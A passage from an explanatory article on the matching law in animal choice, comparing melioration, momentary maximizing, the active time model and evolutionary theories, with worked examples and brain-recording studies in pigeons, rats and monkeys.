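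Matching can earn a forager less than it would get by dividing its visits differently. Suppose it makes 60 visits a minute, divided between a VI 60 s option and a hive that refills exactly 60 seconds after the last disturbance, so that a visit to the hive is rewarded only if the forager happens to have left it alone for that long. The best plan is to visit the hive about once a minute on average and spend all other visits on the VI option, which earns about 59 rewards an hour from the VI option and 22 from the hive. To match, the forager must visit the hive about four times a minute, because its rewards per visit fall to those of the VI option only at that rate. These frequent disturbances cut the hive's yield to about 4 rewards an hour, and the total falls from 81 to 63.

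Guo and Hermundstad found that matching falls furthest short of the best policy in poor environments, where resources come back slowly. When resources return quickly, nearly every visit is rewarded, and matching is almost the same as the best policy. They also found that the best policy leaves an option whose refill rate fluctuates with a lower average return than a steady one. The same calculation applies when an animal is unsure how good an option is. Animals usually learn more about the richer option because they visit it more often, so they may be less certain about the poorer one. The best policy would then leave the poorer option with the lower return, which is undermatching. If so, undermatching should shrink as an animal learns its environment.

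The theory's main limitation is that its forager has no memory. An animal that could time 60 seconds would visit the hive just after it refilled and collect a reward every time. Guo and Hermundstad note that many animals can track time. They also assumed that a resource stays until the forager collects it, which leaves out VR schedules, where any chance the animal doesn't take is lost.

### Matching as a cheap rule

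Even where matching is not the best policy, it may be worth using because it is so simple to follow. Kubanek (2024) tested this idea in a preprint, *Matching provides efficient decisions*, using 9,000 simulated choice situations with two to ten options. The reward from each option rose with effort, along curves of various shapes. A matching decision-maker first divided its effort equally, measured the reward from each option, and then reallocated its effort in proportion to those rewards.

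After this single evaluation, matching earned about 90% of the largest possible reward on average. A maximizing decision-maker needed at least 16 evaluations on average to do as well. With simulated VI schedules, where rewards arrived at random, matching earned 87% after one evaluation, and maximizing needed 29 evaluations to do as well. Putting all effort into the option that looked best did much worse than matching when there were many options, earning 53% with ten options, compared with 85% for matching.

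The 90% is an average over situations that Kubanek chose, and most of his curves flatten as effort increases, which favors matching. A better method of searching for the best division could also reduce the number of evaluations a maximizer needs and so narrow the gap. Particular cases can also fall well below the average. On the VI 40 s and VR 25 pair, a bird that started with an even split and applied Kubanek's rule once would give the VI key 54% of its pecks and earn 152 rewards an hour, or 75% of the maximum. If it kept applying the rule, it would settle at 60% and earn 144. Repeating the rule lowers the reward here, although it raised the reward slightly on average in Kubanek's simulations.

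Kubanek and Snyder had earlier proposed that a better rule would demand more of the brain. They trained two monkeys to choose between two targets, with either an eye movement or a reach, for drinks of varying size. The average drink was 1.5 or 3 times as large on one side as on the other, and the better side changed without warning after 7 to 17 trials. Rewards were not held for later on the side the monkey had not chosen, so the task lacked the feature that makes matching earn well on VI schedules.

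When the ratio of drink sizes was 1.5 to 1, the monkeys chose the richer side on 60.0% and 61.6% of trials, and when it was 3 to 1, on 73.5% and 71.9%. Choosing in proportion to the drink sizes would give 60% and 75%. Kubanek and Snyder then fitted the choices with a model in which a monkey estimates the value of each side from recent rewards and compares the two. When they adjusted the model to earn as much as possible instead of imitating the monkeys, it chose the richer side more often and earned substantially more. The main difference was that the monkeys responded much less sharply to differences in value when comparing the two sides.

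To see why, they simulated the comparison with noisy nerve cells. Making it sharper required an exponentially growing number of cells, so they suggested that the monkeys' behavior was a compromise between earning enough and keeping the computation manageable. The simulation shows that this constraint could exist, but not that it limited these monkeys.

The monkeys matched their choices to the sizes on offer instead of the amounts they obtained, so their behavior isn't matching in Herrnstein's sense, although Kubanek and Snyder call it matching. If a monkey chooses the richer side on 60% of trials and the drinks there are 1.5 times as large, that side supplies 69% of what the monkey drinks. The returns are unequal, as they are for people who match probabilities. Noise in the brain may therefore help explain why animals don't settle on the better option, but it doesn't explain why their returns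 are nearly equal on VI schedules.

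## What process produces matching?

The matching law describes thousands of choices added together, but a pigeon makes them one at a time. The way it chooses must bring the returns from the two keys close together, even on schedules where the bird gets nearly a third less food as a result. In 1980 Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed that the process is melioration (from the Latin word for "better"), a steady shift toward whichever option currently gives the higher return. Rival theories explain matching by timing, memory or a kind of natural selection among behaviors. Nearly all of these theories produce matching on two VI schedules, so researchers have needed other experiments to tell them apart.

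### The melioration equation

Zschache (2016), in *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, quotes the original statement of the theory: "behaviour shifts toward higher local rates of reinforcement". An option's local rate is its return, measured here per unit of time. Vaughan and Herrnstein later wrote this as an equation. With p1 as option 1's share of the animal's choices, and v1 and v2 as the two returns,

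dp1/dt = f(v1 − v2)

The left side is the rate at which option 1's share changes. The function f increases with its input and is zero when its input is zero. So option 1's share grows when its return is higher than option 2's, shrinks when its return is lower, and stays the same when the two returns are equal. A larger difference produces a faster change. The equation includes neither total reward nor the effect of the animal's choices on later returns.

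Suppose a bird divides its time between a VI 60 s schedule on the left and a VI 180 s schedule on the right, and switches often enough to collect nearly all of the 60 rewards an hour available on the left and the 20 on the right. Its return from each side, in rewards per hour spent there, then depends on how it divides its time.

| Share of time on the left key | Left return (rewards per hour spent there) | Right return | Direction of the shift |
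|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 40 | Toward the left |
| 75% | 80 | 80 | None |
| 90% | 67 | 200 | Toward the right |

When a bird spends more time on a VI key, it earns the same income over a longer time, so the key's return falls. If the bird spends more than 75% of its time on the left key, the right key gives the better return and the bird shifts back toward it. If it spends less than 75%, the left key gives the better return and the bird shifts the other way. It settles where the two returns are equal, which is matching.

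On two unequal VR schedules, the difference in return never disappears, so the better key's share of responses keeps growing until it reaches 100%. This explains why most of Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons showed exclusive preference.

Equal returns are stable only if an option yields less as the animal uses it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right key always yields 0.04 rewards per peck, while the left key yields 0.02 plus 0.04 times its share of the pecks. The returns are equal when the left key gets 50% of the pecks. A bird that starts with 51% of its pecks on the left key finds that key slightly better, shifts further toward it, and ends up pecking only the left key, for 0.06 rewards per peck. A bird that starts at 49% follows the same rule but ends up pecking only the right key, for 0.04, a third less.

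### Why the resting point can be a poor one

Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), used an imaginary tennis player to show how a player who meliorates can lose points. With the opponent at the net, the player can hit a lob over the opponent's head or a passing shot to the side. Both shots work better as a surprise, but surprise matters more for lobs. Herrnstein supposed that a lob wins the point 90% of the time when the opponent never expects one and 10% when the opponent always does. For passing shots, the figures are 40% and 30%. The opponent bases these expectations on the player's recent choices.

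| Share of lobs | Points won per lob | Points won per passing shot | Points won overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 39% | 59% | 34% | 44% |
| 67% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 100% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

A meliorating player, who keeps shifting toward the more successful shot, settles at two thirds lobs and wins 37% of the points. The best mix, at about 39% lobs, wins 44%. A meliorating player would move away from that mix because lobs still win far more often than passing shots there. But each extra lob makes all the player's other lobs less surprising and so less likely to win, and comparing average returns leaves out that loss.

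In a 1986 experiment by Heyman and Herrnstein, on schedules much like a VI-VR pair, two pigeons began close to the division of choices that earned the most food. Over several weeks they drifted toward matching, and their food rate fell by more than a third. Melioration predicts this kind of gradual drift, but an experimenter would have to control the returns directly to show that differences in return caused it.

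### Vaughan's test

In 1981, Vaughan ran an experiment with three pigeons and two keys. How a bird divided its time between the keys during one four-minute period determined the reward rate on each key during the next. Vaughan could therefore choose, for each division of time, which key had the higher return and how much food the bird got overall.

In the first condition, melioration and maximizing both predicted that a bird would spend between 12.5% and 25% of its time on the right key. All three birds did so. Vaughan then changed the schedules so that a bird would still get the most food by staying in that range, but melioration predicted a shift to between 75% and 87.5%.

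The following invented numbers show how such an arrangement can work. Returns are in rewards per hour spent on a key.

| Share of time on the right key | Returns in the first condition (left, right) | Returns in the second condition (left, right) | Total per hour in both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120, 120 | 120, 120 | 120 |
| 50% | 100, 60 | 60, 100 | 80 |
| 80% | 60, 35 | 40, 40 | 40 |

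A maximizing bird should spend about 20% of its time on the right key in both conditions, since the totals are the same. A meliorating bird at 20% has no reason to move, because the returns on the two keys are equal there. But every bird's division of time varies from period to period. In the first condition, a bird that strays toward 50% finds the left key better and moves back. In the second, it finds the right key better and moves further right until the returns become equal again near 80%, where it earns a third as much as at 20%.

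All three of Vaughan's birds eventually moved into the range that melioration predicted, where they got food at a substantially lower rate. This is evidence against maximizing. It is also evidence against the idea that animals simply try to reduce any deviation from matching, because the birds had to stop matching for a while to get from one range to the other.

Vaughan tested only three birds and did not show that he could shift their preferences back and forth. Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018), in *Melioration revisited*, repeated the test with pigeons, changed the conditions several times, and examined choices within sessions as well as overall. Most of the birds followed the changes in return, even when this meant getting less food. Bland and colleagues added that the birds must be able to detect the difference between the returns. FORRT's replication database entry, *Melioration, Matching,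 and Maximization*, lists no other replication of Vaughan's study.

### What happens when the periods are shorter

Silberberg and Ziriax (1985), in *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure*, thought a different process could explain Vaughan's result. They ran his procedure with pigeons in eight phases. Each period lasted four minutes, as in Vaughan's study, in four of the phases and six seconds in the other four.

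With four-minute periods, the results were like Vaughan's. With six-second periods, the birds' choices fit momentary maximizing, Shimp's rule of always choosing the key more likely to give a reward. They did not fit melioration, matching or maximizing of the overall reward rate. Silberberg and Ziriax, who called Shimp's rule molecular maximizing, also simulated birds that followed it, and the simulated choices resembled the real ones at both period lengths.

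This weakens Vaughan's experiment as evidence for melioration specifically. The schedules don't change within a four-minute period, so a bird that always chooses the key more likely to produce a reward will spend more time on the key with the richer schedule, much as a meliorating bird would. With six-second periods, a single three-second visit to a key accounts for half of the time used to set the next rates.

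However, melioration does not specify the period over which an animal measures its returns. An animal that averages over several minutes can't follow rates that change every six seconds, so a supporter could say that the procedure was too fast for melioration to work. This reply is reasonable, but it also shows how much the equation leaves unspecified. Zschache similarly objects that nobody can work out an animal's long-run behavior until someone specifies the function f.

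His own solution was to write melioration as Q-learning, a standard algorithm from computer science. The learner keeps an average of all the rewards from each option and chooses the option with the higher average. It picks at random on a tenth of its choices, which keeps it from abandoning an option after a few bad results.

In *The active time model of concurrent choice*, Cleaveland and Roma (2024) simulated a learner that compares the returns over its most recent responses. On VI 20 s and VI 60 s schedules, where the richer key supplies 75% of the rewards, the learner gave that key 62% of its responses when it looked back over 15 responses and 69% when it looked back over 60. A short memory contains few rewards, so the learner estimates the returns poorly and splits its choices more evenly. Melioration can therefore produce undermatching without any extra assumption.

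### Choosing the likelier key each time

Momentary maximizing produces matching through a regular cycle of pecks. Suppose a bird pecks once a second, with VI 60 s on the left and VI 180 s on the right, and its last two pecks were left and then right.

| Seconds since the right peck | Chance that a left peck pays | Chance that a right peck pays | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.6% | Left |
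| 2 | 1.7% | 1.1% | Left |
| 3 | 1.67% | 1.66% | Left |
| 4 | 1.7% | 2.2% | Right |

Each left peck resets the left key's chance of reward to a low value, while the right key's chance keeps rising. The bird pecks left three times, then right once, and repeats the cycle. It gives the left key 75% of its pecks, as the matching law predicts, without keeping a record of how often either key has produced a reward.

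The theory predicts the order of the pecks as well as their totals, and the early evidence for it came from the order. Shimp, and later Silberberg and his colleagues, found that the most common sequences were the ones the rule would generate. With equal schedules, pigeons mostly alternated between the keys. When one schedule delivered rewards twice as often as the other, they usually made two pecks on the richer key and one on the poorer.

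John Hinson and John Staddon devised a measure, M, that allows for the irregular timing of real birds' pecks. For each peck, they calculated the difference between the two keys' chances of producing a reward. M is the proportion of the sum of these differences that comes from pecks on the likelier key. A perfect momentary maximizer scores 1, and a bird that ignores the momentary chances scores about 0.5. By late in training, their pigeons scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

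J. Mark Cleaveland found similar scores in 1999 when his pigeons could peck freely. But when he made them wait several seconds between choices, the scores were about 0.5. Those birds stayed on the richer key long after the other had become more likely to produce a reward. Choice in such procedures still comes close to matching, so birds can match without choosing the key more likely to produce a reward.

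Even when birds peck freely, their switching between keys conflicts with momentary maximizing. The longer a bird stays on one key, the more likely food is to be waiting on the other, so a momentary maximizer should become more likely to switch. Several experimenters found instead that the chance of switching stayed about the same however many pecks the bird had already made. Cleaveland's free-pecking birds were as likely to leave the richer key after six seconds there as after one.

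### Timing only the last peck

Cleaveland's active time model is meant to explain how free-pecking birds can score well on M without tracking the time since they last visited the other key. In the model, a bird tracks only the time since its last peck on either key, which he calls active time. One process determines when the bird pecks next, and the length of the pause then sets the probability that it switches keys.

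The time since the last peck is a rough guide to where food is likely to be. Right after a peck, the key just pecked is unlikely to have food ready, so the other key is usually the better choice. After a long pause, a rich key may well have food again, so staying makes more sense. Cleaveland's pigeons behaved roughly this way. On VI 20 s and VI 60 s, they left the richer key 43% of the time when they pecked again within half a second, but only 8% of the time after a pause of two seconds or slightly more. They left the poorer key most of the time after any pause, 90% of the time after the shorter pause and 73% after the longer one.

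These probabilities determine how the bird divides its pecks. Over a long session, it must leave each key as often as it arrives there. If s1 is the chance of leaving the richer key after a peck and s2 the chance of leaving the poorer one, the richer key's share of the pecks is

s2 / (s1 + s2)

With pauses under half a second, this gives 0.90 / (0.43 + 0.90), or 68%. With pauses of about two seconds, it gives 0.73 / (0.08 + 0.73), or 90%. So the model predicts that a bird's overall preference changes with how fast it pecks, even if the schedules stay the same.

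In 2011, Misak and Cleaveland trained pigeons on two pairs of schedules, VI 20 s with VI 40 s and VI 40 s with VI 80 s, each with its own signals. They then offered a choice between the two VI 40 s signals and controlled how long the birds paused before choosing. The birds chose the signal from the poorer pair 55% of the time after short pauses and 71% of the time after long ones. Neither melioration nor momentary maximizing predicts that preference.

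### Two identical schedules, one preferred

Terry Belke had reported a similar preference in 1992. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* describes the arrangement, which John Gibbon later repeated. Pigeons learned to choose between a blue key rewarded on VI 20 s and a red key rewarded on VI 40 s, and at other times between a green key rewarded on VI 40 s and a yellow key rewarded on VI 80 s. In short unrewarded tests, the birds then chose between red and green for the first time. They spent four times as long on green, although both keys had been rewarded on VI 40 s.

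Melioration predicts the opposite, a preference for red. When a bird matches, the return on each key equals the pair's total rewards per hour. The blue and red pair offered up to 180 + 90 = 270 rewards an hour, and the green and yellow pair up to 90 + 45 = 135, so red had given the birds about twice green's return. Momentary maximizing predicts no preference, because the chance of food builds up at the same rate on both keys. The active time model predicts a preference for green, because the birds had learned to leave red quickly and to stay on green.

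A supporter of melioration could answer that the equation describes how choices shift as rewards arrive, and doesn't obviously apply to the first few minutes of an unrewarded choice between keys the bird has never seen together. The birds may have carried over their habits of staying and leaving. But if so, those habits are an important part of how birds choose, and melioration does not describe them.

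Scalar expectancy theory, developed by Gibbon, can also produce matching. A bird remembers the intervals between rewards on each key, picks one remembered interval for each key at random, and chooses the key with the shorter one. Gibbon revised the theory so that birds also leave a key sooner if it comes from a pair that gives more rewards overall. This version predicts Belke's result. It also predicts that birds trained on a pair of VI 30 s keys and a pair of VI 60 s keys will prefer the VI 60 s key when given one key from each pair. Brown and Cleaveland ran this experiment in 2009, and on average the birds had no preference.

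Cleaveland and Roma compared all four models with evidence from pairs of VI schedules.

| Observation | Melioration | Momentary maximizing | Gibbon's revised theory | Active time model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices roughly match rewards | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Free-pecking birds tend to choose the likelier key | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Birds are as likely to switch after a long stay as after a short one | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
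| Birds prefer the VI 40 s key from the poorer pair | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Birds are indifferent between VI 30 s and VI 60 s keys from separate pairs | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

The comparison favors the active time model more than it should, because the model's switching probabilities came from Cleaveland's pigeons, and the same birds' pecking patterns were part of the data used to test it. The rival models instead generated their choices from a rule. The tests with new pairs of keys are better evidence, since the birds had not chosen between those keys during training.

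Melioration's poor result on the order of pecks also depends on how Cleaveland and Roma simulated it. Their learner always chose the key with the higher recent return. Because rewards were rare, the estimated returns fluctuated and the learner made long runs on both keys, with M scores between 0.17 and 0.31. Vaughan and Herrnstein's equation describes a gradual change in the bird's overall division of choices and does not specify the order of those choices. A bird that meliorated slowly and chose at random within its current division would score about 0.5. This would still be lower than the scores of birds that pecked freely, but close to those of birds that had to wait between choices.

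Cleaveland and Roma acknowledge that nobody knows where the switching probabilities come from, or whether a changeover delay would alter them. They simulated no delay, although most matching experiments use one. The model also describes only settled behavior, so it can't explain why Vaughan's birds changed how they divided their time.

### Natural selection among behaviors

In 2004 McDowell proposed a theory that treats an animal's possible behaviors as an evolving population, with rewards acting as natural selection. It does not require the animal to compare options or time its pecks. *Approximating McDowell's Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics with Stochastic Neural Networks* (Riley, 2022) describes the steps. Each behavior is a string of binary digits. The simulated animal emits one behavior, and the outcome affects which behaviors become parents of the next generation. Pairs of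 parents combine their digits to produce new behaviors, and random mutations change some of the digits.

A much simplified version shows why this could lead to matching. Suppose that each reward replaces 2% of the population with behaviors of the kind just rewarded. If 75% of the population is "peck left", a reward on the left converts 2% of the other 25%, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the left's share. A reward on the right converts 2% of the left's 75%, which takes away 1.5 points. The two effects balance when the left supplies three times as many rewards as the right, or 75% of the total, which matches its share of the population.

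Mutation turns some left pecks into right pecks and some right pecks into left. It converts more pecks of the more common kind, so it pushes the population toward an even split and causes undermatching. If mutation has the same effect as adding five rewards an hour to each side, a bird earning 45 rewards an hour on the left and 15 on the right will peck in the ratio 50:20, or 71% on the left instead of the 75% that exact matching predicts.

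In this simplified version, the left key's share also grows on average when that key has the higher return and shrinks when it has the lower. So a population that evolves this way meliorates, even though nothing in it measures or compares the returns. On unequal VR schedules, it should therefore move almost entirely to the better key. In *An evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics applied to concurrent ratio schedules*, simulated animals that followed McDowell's full theory came close to exclusive preference when the ratios were unequal.

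On pairs of interval schedules, the simulated animals' choices follow the generalized matching law, with sensitivities similar to those of live animals. The model's rules don't include that law, which makes the agreement more impressive than a fitted curve. In *Computational Model of Selection by Consequences*, Kulubekova compared simulated animals with pigeons on rapidly changing schedules. She reported strong support for the theory, including that both showed brief surges of preference.

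In *Monkey See Computer Do*, Chi compared the theory's simulated animals with rhesus monkeys. Both had similar fitted values of the generalized matching law and responded similarly to individual rewards, but the simulated animals adapted more quickly when the schedules changed without a signal. A theory can therefore match an animal's overall choices while predicting the wrong speed of learning. Riley also notes that the theory has no good way to generalize across complex situations and is not biologically plausible.

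### Do animals use only one process?

James MacDonall argued that a bird at either key chooses whether to stay or switch, rather than choosing between the two keys as melioration assumes. When the keys are on VI 40 s and VI 80 s, staying at the first key is rewarded on VI 40 s and switching away from it is rewarded on VI 80 s. At the second key, the schedules are reversed. When MacDonall broke this symmetry by setting separate schedules for staying and switching at each key, the generalized matching law no longer fitted the birds' choices, but a version based on staying and switching did.

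Other evidence suggests that the process depends on what the animal can keep track of. Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for whichever patterns of pecks they had been making least often. When a pattern was a single stay or switch, the birds learned to alternate, which earned the most food. When a pattern was a pair of pecks, only some birds found the best sequence. With patterns of three pecks, none did, and their choices looked random. A bird might follow the momentary chances of reward when the pattern is short enough to learn and use a cruder rule when it is not.

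The evidence from doves is equally mixed. In Wynne (1986), *Foraging in the Barbary Dove*, the birds pecked two keys on independent interval schedules. Wynne tested melioration by checking whether each key's share of past rewards controlled the doves' later choices, and found no sign that it did. This did not quite test Herrnstein and Vaughan's equation, which compares returns rather than shares of reward. The doves also did not generally choose the key more likely to give a reward. But their first peck after a switch was well timed, as momentary maximizing predicts, although the changeover delay made this harder to judge.

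Cleaveland and Roma conclude that animals probably match by several processes, and that the experimental procedure may determine which one they use. Williams and Bell's results with pigeons support this. When the birds had to peck a separate key to change from one schedule to the other, their preferences followed overall reward rates. When they could move freely between two keys, they seemed to rely on learned patterns of switching. But if researchers can attribute every conflicting result to a different process, the individual theories become much harder to refute. The claim that animals use several processes is testable only if researchers say in advance which procedures should produce melioration and which should produce momentary maximizing or control by active time.

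## How quickly do animals adjust, and what does the brain keep track of?

Melioration doesn't specify how far back an animal looks when it compares returns. Herrnstein's 1961 data can't show this, because his pigeons had collected at least 660 rewards on a pair of schedules before the five sessions he analyzed. To see how fast animals adjust, later experimenters changed the reward ratio often and without warning, and examined the choices that followed each reward.

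### Several reward ratios in one session

Davison and Baum (2000), in *Choice in a variable environment*, trained six pigeons in sessions of seven periods, each with a different ratio of rewards between two keys. The ratios came in an irregular order, with a ten-second blackout between periods, and no signal showed which ratio was in force. In the first part of the experiment, the schedules offered about one reward every 27 seconds. Each condition lasted 50 sessions, and Davison and Baum used data from only the last 35, when the birds were already familiar with frequent changes.

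The birds' preferences shifted quickly within each period. Their sensitivity to the reward ratio rose as rewards arrived and leveled off after about eight rewards. When several rewards in a row came from the same key, each added less to the preference than the one before, but a single reward from the other key always had a large effect. Some of the preference from one period carried over into the next.

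A bird gets little evidence about the ratio in such short periods. Rodewald, Hughes and Pitts (2010), in *Development and Maintenance of Choice in a Dynamic Environment*, tested four pigeons on a similar procedure, with ratios from 27:1 to 1:27 and ten rewards in each period. The chance that the first nine rewards all come from the richer key is 72% in a 27:1 period and 39% in a 9:1 period, so a bird that has had nine rewards in a row from the left key can't tell which of these ratios is in force.

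If the bird knew the seven possible ratios and weighed them correctly, its best estimate would be that the left key supplies 93% of the rewards, or about 13:1. In a 27:1 period, a bird that matched its choices to this estimate would undermatch, with a sensitivity of about 0.78, even though it had made no mistake.

### How fast could an animal adjust?

Gallistel, Mark and colleagues (2001) compared rats with an ideal detector, a calculation that uses all the evidence in the rewards to judge whether reward rates have changed. When the rates changed between and within every session, the rats adjusted about as fast as the ideal detector could detect the changes.

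A simplified example shows how much evidence is needed to detect a change in the reward ratio. Suppose the left lever has supplied four rewards for every one from the right, and the ratio then reverses. The right lever supplies 20% of rewards under the old ratio and 80% under the new one, so each reward from the right multiplies the odds of a reversal by four, and each reward from the left divides them by four. If the odds start at 100 to 1 against a reversal, the right lever must deliver four more rewards than the left before a reversal is more likely than not. After a real reversal, that takes an average of about seven rewards from both levers combined. With a ratio of 2:1 instead of 4:1, it takes about 21.

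Vanya Stoilova and colleagues, in *A Free-Operant Reward-Tracking Paradigm to Study Neural Mechanisms*, found that rats keep adjusting for much longer than this. Three rats poked their noses into two ports for water, one on a VI 15 s schedule and the other on VI 45 s. The schedules swapped sides every three sessions, once a session or every 20 minutes. The rats' choices followed the rewards closely at all three speeds, but they had not fully adjusted after 20 minutes, even though the schedules had offered more than 100 rewards by then. So a rat can detect a change quickly and still take a long time to adjust fully.

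The speed of the shifts led Gallistel to question what rewards do. The traditional answer is the law of effect, which holds that a reward strengthens the behavior that came before it. Gallistel's *Deconstructing law of effect* describes another possibility. An animal might follow a fixed policy, such as dividing its time in proportion to the income from each place, and rewards might change only the information that the policy uses. Similarly, someone who always shops at the cheaper of two stores is still following the same rule when a price change makes them switch stores.

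Fast adjustment alone doesn't show whether animals follow a fixed policy or have their behavior strengthened by reward, because strengthening in large steps is also fast. *Is Matching Innate?* (Gallistel, King and colleagues, 2007) provides stronger evidence for a fixed policy. Mice with no experimental experience had access to two feeding hoppers, and from the outset they matched the length of their visits to the food income from each hopper. If strengthening produced matching gradually, the mice should have come closer to it as they gained experience.

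### Giving recent rewards the most weight

Sugrue, Corrado and Newsome (*Matching Behavior and the Representation of Value in the Parietal Cortex*, 2004) studied the same question in two rhesus monkeys while recording their brain activity. On each trial, a monkey stared at a cross in the middle of a screen while a green circle appeared on one side and a red circle on the other. When the cross turned white, the monkey looked at one of the circles. If that color was baited, the monkey got a drop of juice.

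The two colors together received about 0.35 rewards per trial. One color's rate could be one, three, six or eight times the other's, and the ratio changed without a signal after about 100 trials. The experiment also used a version of the changeover delay, in which a monkey that switched colors could not collect a reward until it had chosen the new color twice in a row. More than 95% of the time after switching, the monkeys made the second choice, so the researchers counted the two choices as one.

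The model that Sugrue and colleagues used keeps a running average of the income from each color. After each trial, it updates the average as follows:

new income = (1 − 1/τ) × old income + (1/τ) × reward

The reward is 1 if the color has just paid and 0 if it has not, and τ (tau) sets how many trials the average covers. The model then chooses green with a probability equal to green's share of the total income:

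P(green) = income from green / (income from green + income from red)

When τ is 5, the last trial's reward has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and a reward from ten trials ago less than 3%. Here is an example of four trials, starting from invented incomes of 0.20 for green and 0.10 for red.

| Trial | Choice and outcome | Green's income afterward | Red's income afterward | Chance of choosing green next |
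|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.20 | 0.10 | 67% |
| 1 | Green, reward | 0.36 | 0.08 | 82% |
| 2 | Green, nothing | 0.29 | 0.06 | 82% |
| 3 | Red, reward | 0.23 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 4 | Red, nothing | 0.18 | 0.20 | 48% |

One reward from red moves the model from a strong preference for green to near indifference, much as a reward from the other key moved Davison and Baum's pigeons. An unrewarded choice has no effect on the next one, because both incomes shrink by a fifth. Unlike melioration, the model never calculates a return, so it needs no record of how often it chose each color.

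Lau and Glimcher (2005), in *Dynamic Response-by-Response Models of Matching Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested two monkeys in trials that resembled Herrnstein's schedules. In each session, the frequency or size of the rewards changed between blocks without a signal. Once the monkeys had adjusted to a block, their choices followed the generalized matching law. Predicting each choice, however, required knowing the monkeys' past choices as well as their rewards. Recent rewards had the strongest effect, but past choices also had an effect, whether or not they had been rewarded.

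Suppose a reward from green on the last trial adds 1 to the natural logarithm of the odds that a monkey chooses green, and having just chosen green subtracts 0.5. The total is 0.5 after a rewarded green choice, so the monkey chooses green again 62% of the time, and −0.5 after an unrewarded one, so it chooses green again 38% of the time. The monkey therefore tends to switch colors after an unrewarded choice, which makes sense when a reward may be waiting on the other color. The income model can't produce this behavior.

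### What the neurons signal

Sugrue and colleagues recorded from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of parietal cortex toward the top and back of the brain. Cells there become active when a monkey is about to look at a particular part of the screen. The recorded neurons' activity varied from trial to trial with the target's relative value, as the income model calculated it from a running average of recent rewards. The running average that summarized the monkeys' choices was therefore also related to activity in their brains.

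It is less clear that the neurons signaled value. In the income model, a target's relative value equals the monkey's chance of choosing it, so LIP cells that follow value may only be signaling how likely the monkey is to look at the target. To separate the two, an experimenter would need options that differ in value but are equally likely to be chosen. For example, a monkey might nearly always choose a target worth five times as much as the alternative, and also one worth ten times as much. A value signal should differ between these cases, but a choice signal should hardly change.

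Rorie, Gao and colleagues (2010) noted in *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making* that single LIP neurons also carry information about decisions based on what the monkey sees. This suggests that LIP helps select the next eye movement using whatever evidence is relevant, rather than storing the record of past rewards.

Other brain regions may track more than average income. *Primate prefrontal neurons signal economic risk* describes recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while two monkeys chose between two objects for liquid rewards. As with baited targets, an object became more likely to give a reward the longer a monkey left it alone. No cue showed this, so the monkey had to remember its past choices and rewards. Some neurons signaled risk, which depended on how much the recent rewards had varied. When the reward's size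 is fixed, this risk is greatest at a 50% chance of reward and zero when the reward is certain. The matching law has no term for risk, although two options with the same income can differ in risk.

### Averaging over fast and slow timescales

Iigaya and colleagues reanalyzed the data from Sugrue's two monkeys. When they plotted green's share of the choices against its share of the rewards, the slope was usually between 0.6 and 0.9, while exact matching would give a slope of 1. (They plotted shares instead of logarithms, so these slopes are not the same as the sensitivity, a.) They argued that the monkeys kept averages over several timescales at once, some covering a few trials and others a thousand or more. The income that determined a choice was a weighted sum:

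income = w_fast × fast average + w_slow × slow average

The two weights add up to 1. Over many blocks, green and red produced rewards equally often, so the slow averages were nearly equal and shifted the monkey's choices toward an even split.

Suppose green gives 0.30 rewards per trial in the current block and red gives 0.05, so green supplies 86% of the rewards. The slow average for each color is 0.175. With a weight of 0.3 on the slow average, green's income is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.175, or about 0.26, and red's is about 0.09. The monkey then chooses green 75% of the time and undermatches.

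The slow average is useful because the fast one is noisy. If the fast average has a τ of 5 and each trial's reward is independent of the others, its estimate of green's rate will typically be off by about 0.15, half the true rate of 0.30. The slow average hardly fluctuates, but it doesn't match the current block's rate. The next table shows how the weighting affects the estimate of green's rate. The typical error includes both chance fluctuations and the pull toward the long-run average.

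| Weight on the slow average | Average estimate of green's rate | Typical error | Choices of green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 50% |

The most accurate estimate of the reward rates comes from a mixture, and a monkey that uses it undermatches. Matching would earn more if the monkey knew the true rates, but it has to infer them from a few dozen rewards. Iigaya and colleagues simulated the schedules that one of the monkeys had faced and found that total reward was also highest at an intermediate weight.

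The monkeys' choices fit this explanation. When the monkeys undermatched more, their choices fluctuated less, and when their choices fluctuated less, they collected more of the available reward. The direct relation between undermatching and reward was weaker, and in one of the two monkeys it was not statistically significant.

Iigaya and colleagues also fitted the model to each session and found that the weight on the slow average rose and fell with undermatching. They considered this inconclusive, because any slowly drifting color preference would produce the same correlation, even one unrelated to past rewards. So they tested directly whether old rewards affected later choices. In some sessions, green happened to yield more reward than red overall. If the monkeys used slow averages, they should then have favored green in later sessions. They did, and the effect lasted for hundreds or thousands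 of trials, longer in periods when the monkeys undermatched more.

This is good evidence that old rewards affect choice, but the claim that undermatching is a strategy is based on correlations between slow changes in two animals. The effect of old rewards lasted longer when recent days had included more trials and faded sooner after long breaks, which looks like ordinary remembering and forgetting. The blocks stayed about the same length, so the best weighting of old and recent rewards should not have changed, yet the monkeys' weighting drifted for months. Iigaya and colleagues did not explain this drift.

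A sharper test would give one color a higher reward rate over many sessions. If slow averages cause undermatching, a monkey's choices should then be biased toward that color. If the monkey undermatches because it credits rewards to the wrong color or sometimes chooses at random, its choices should still be biased toward an even split.

### What animals do after a choice that doesn't pay

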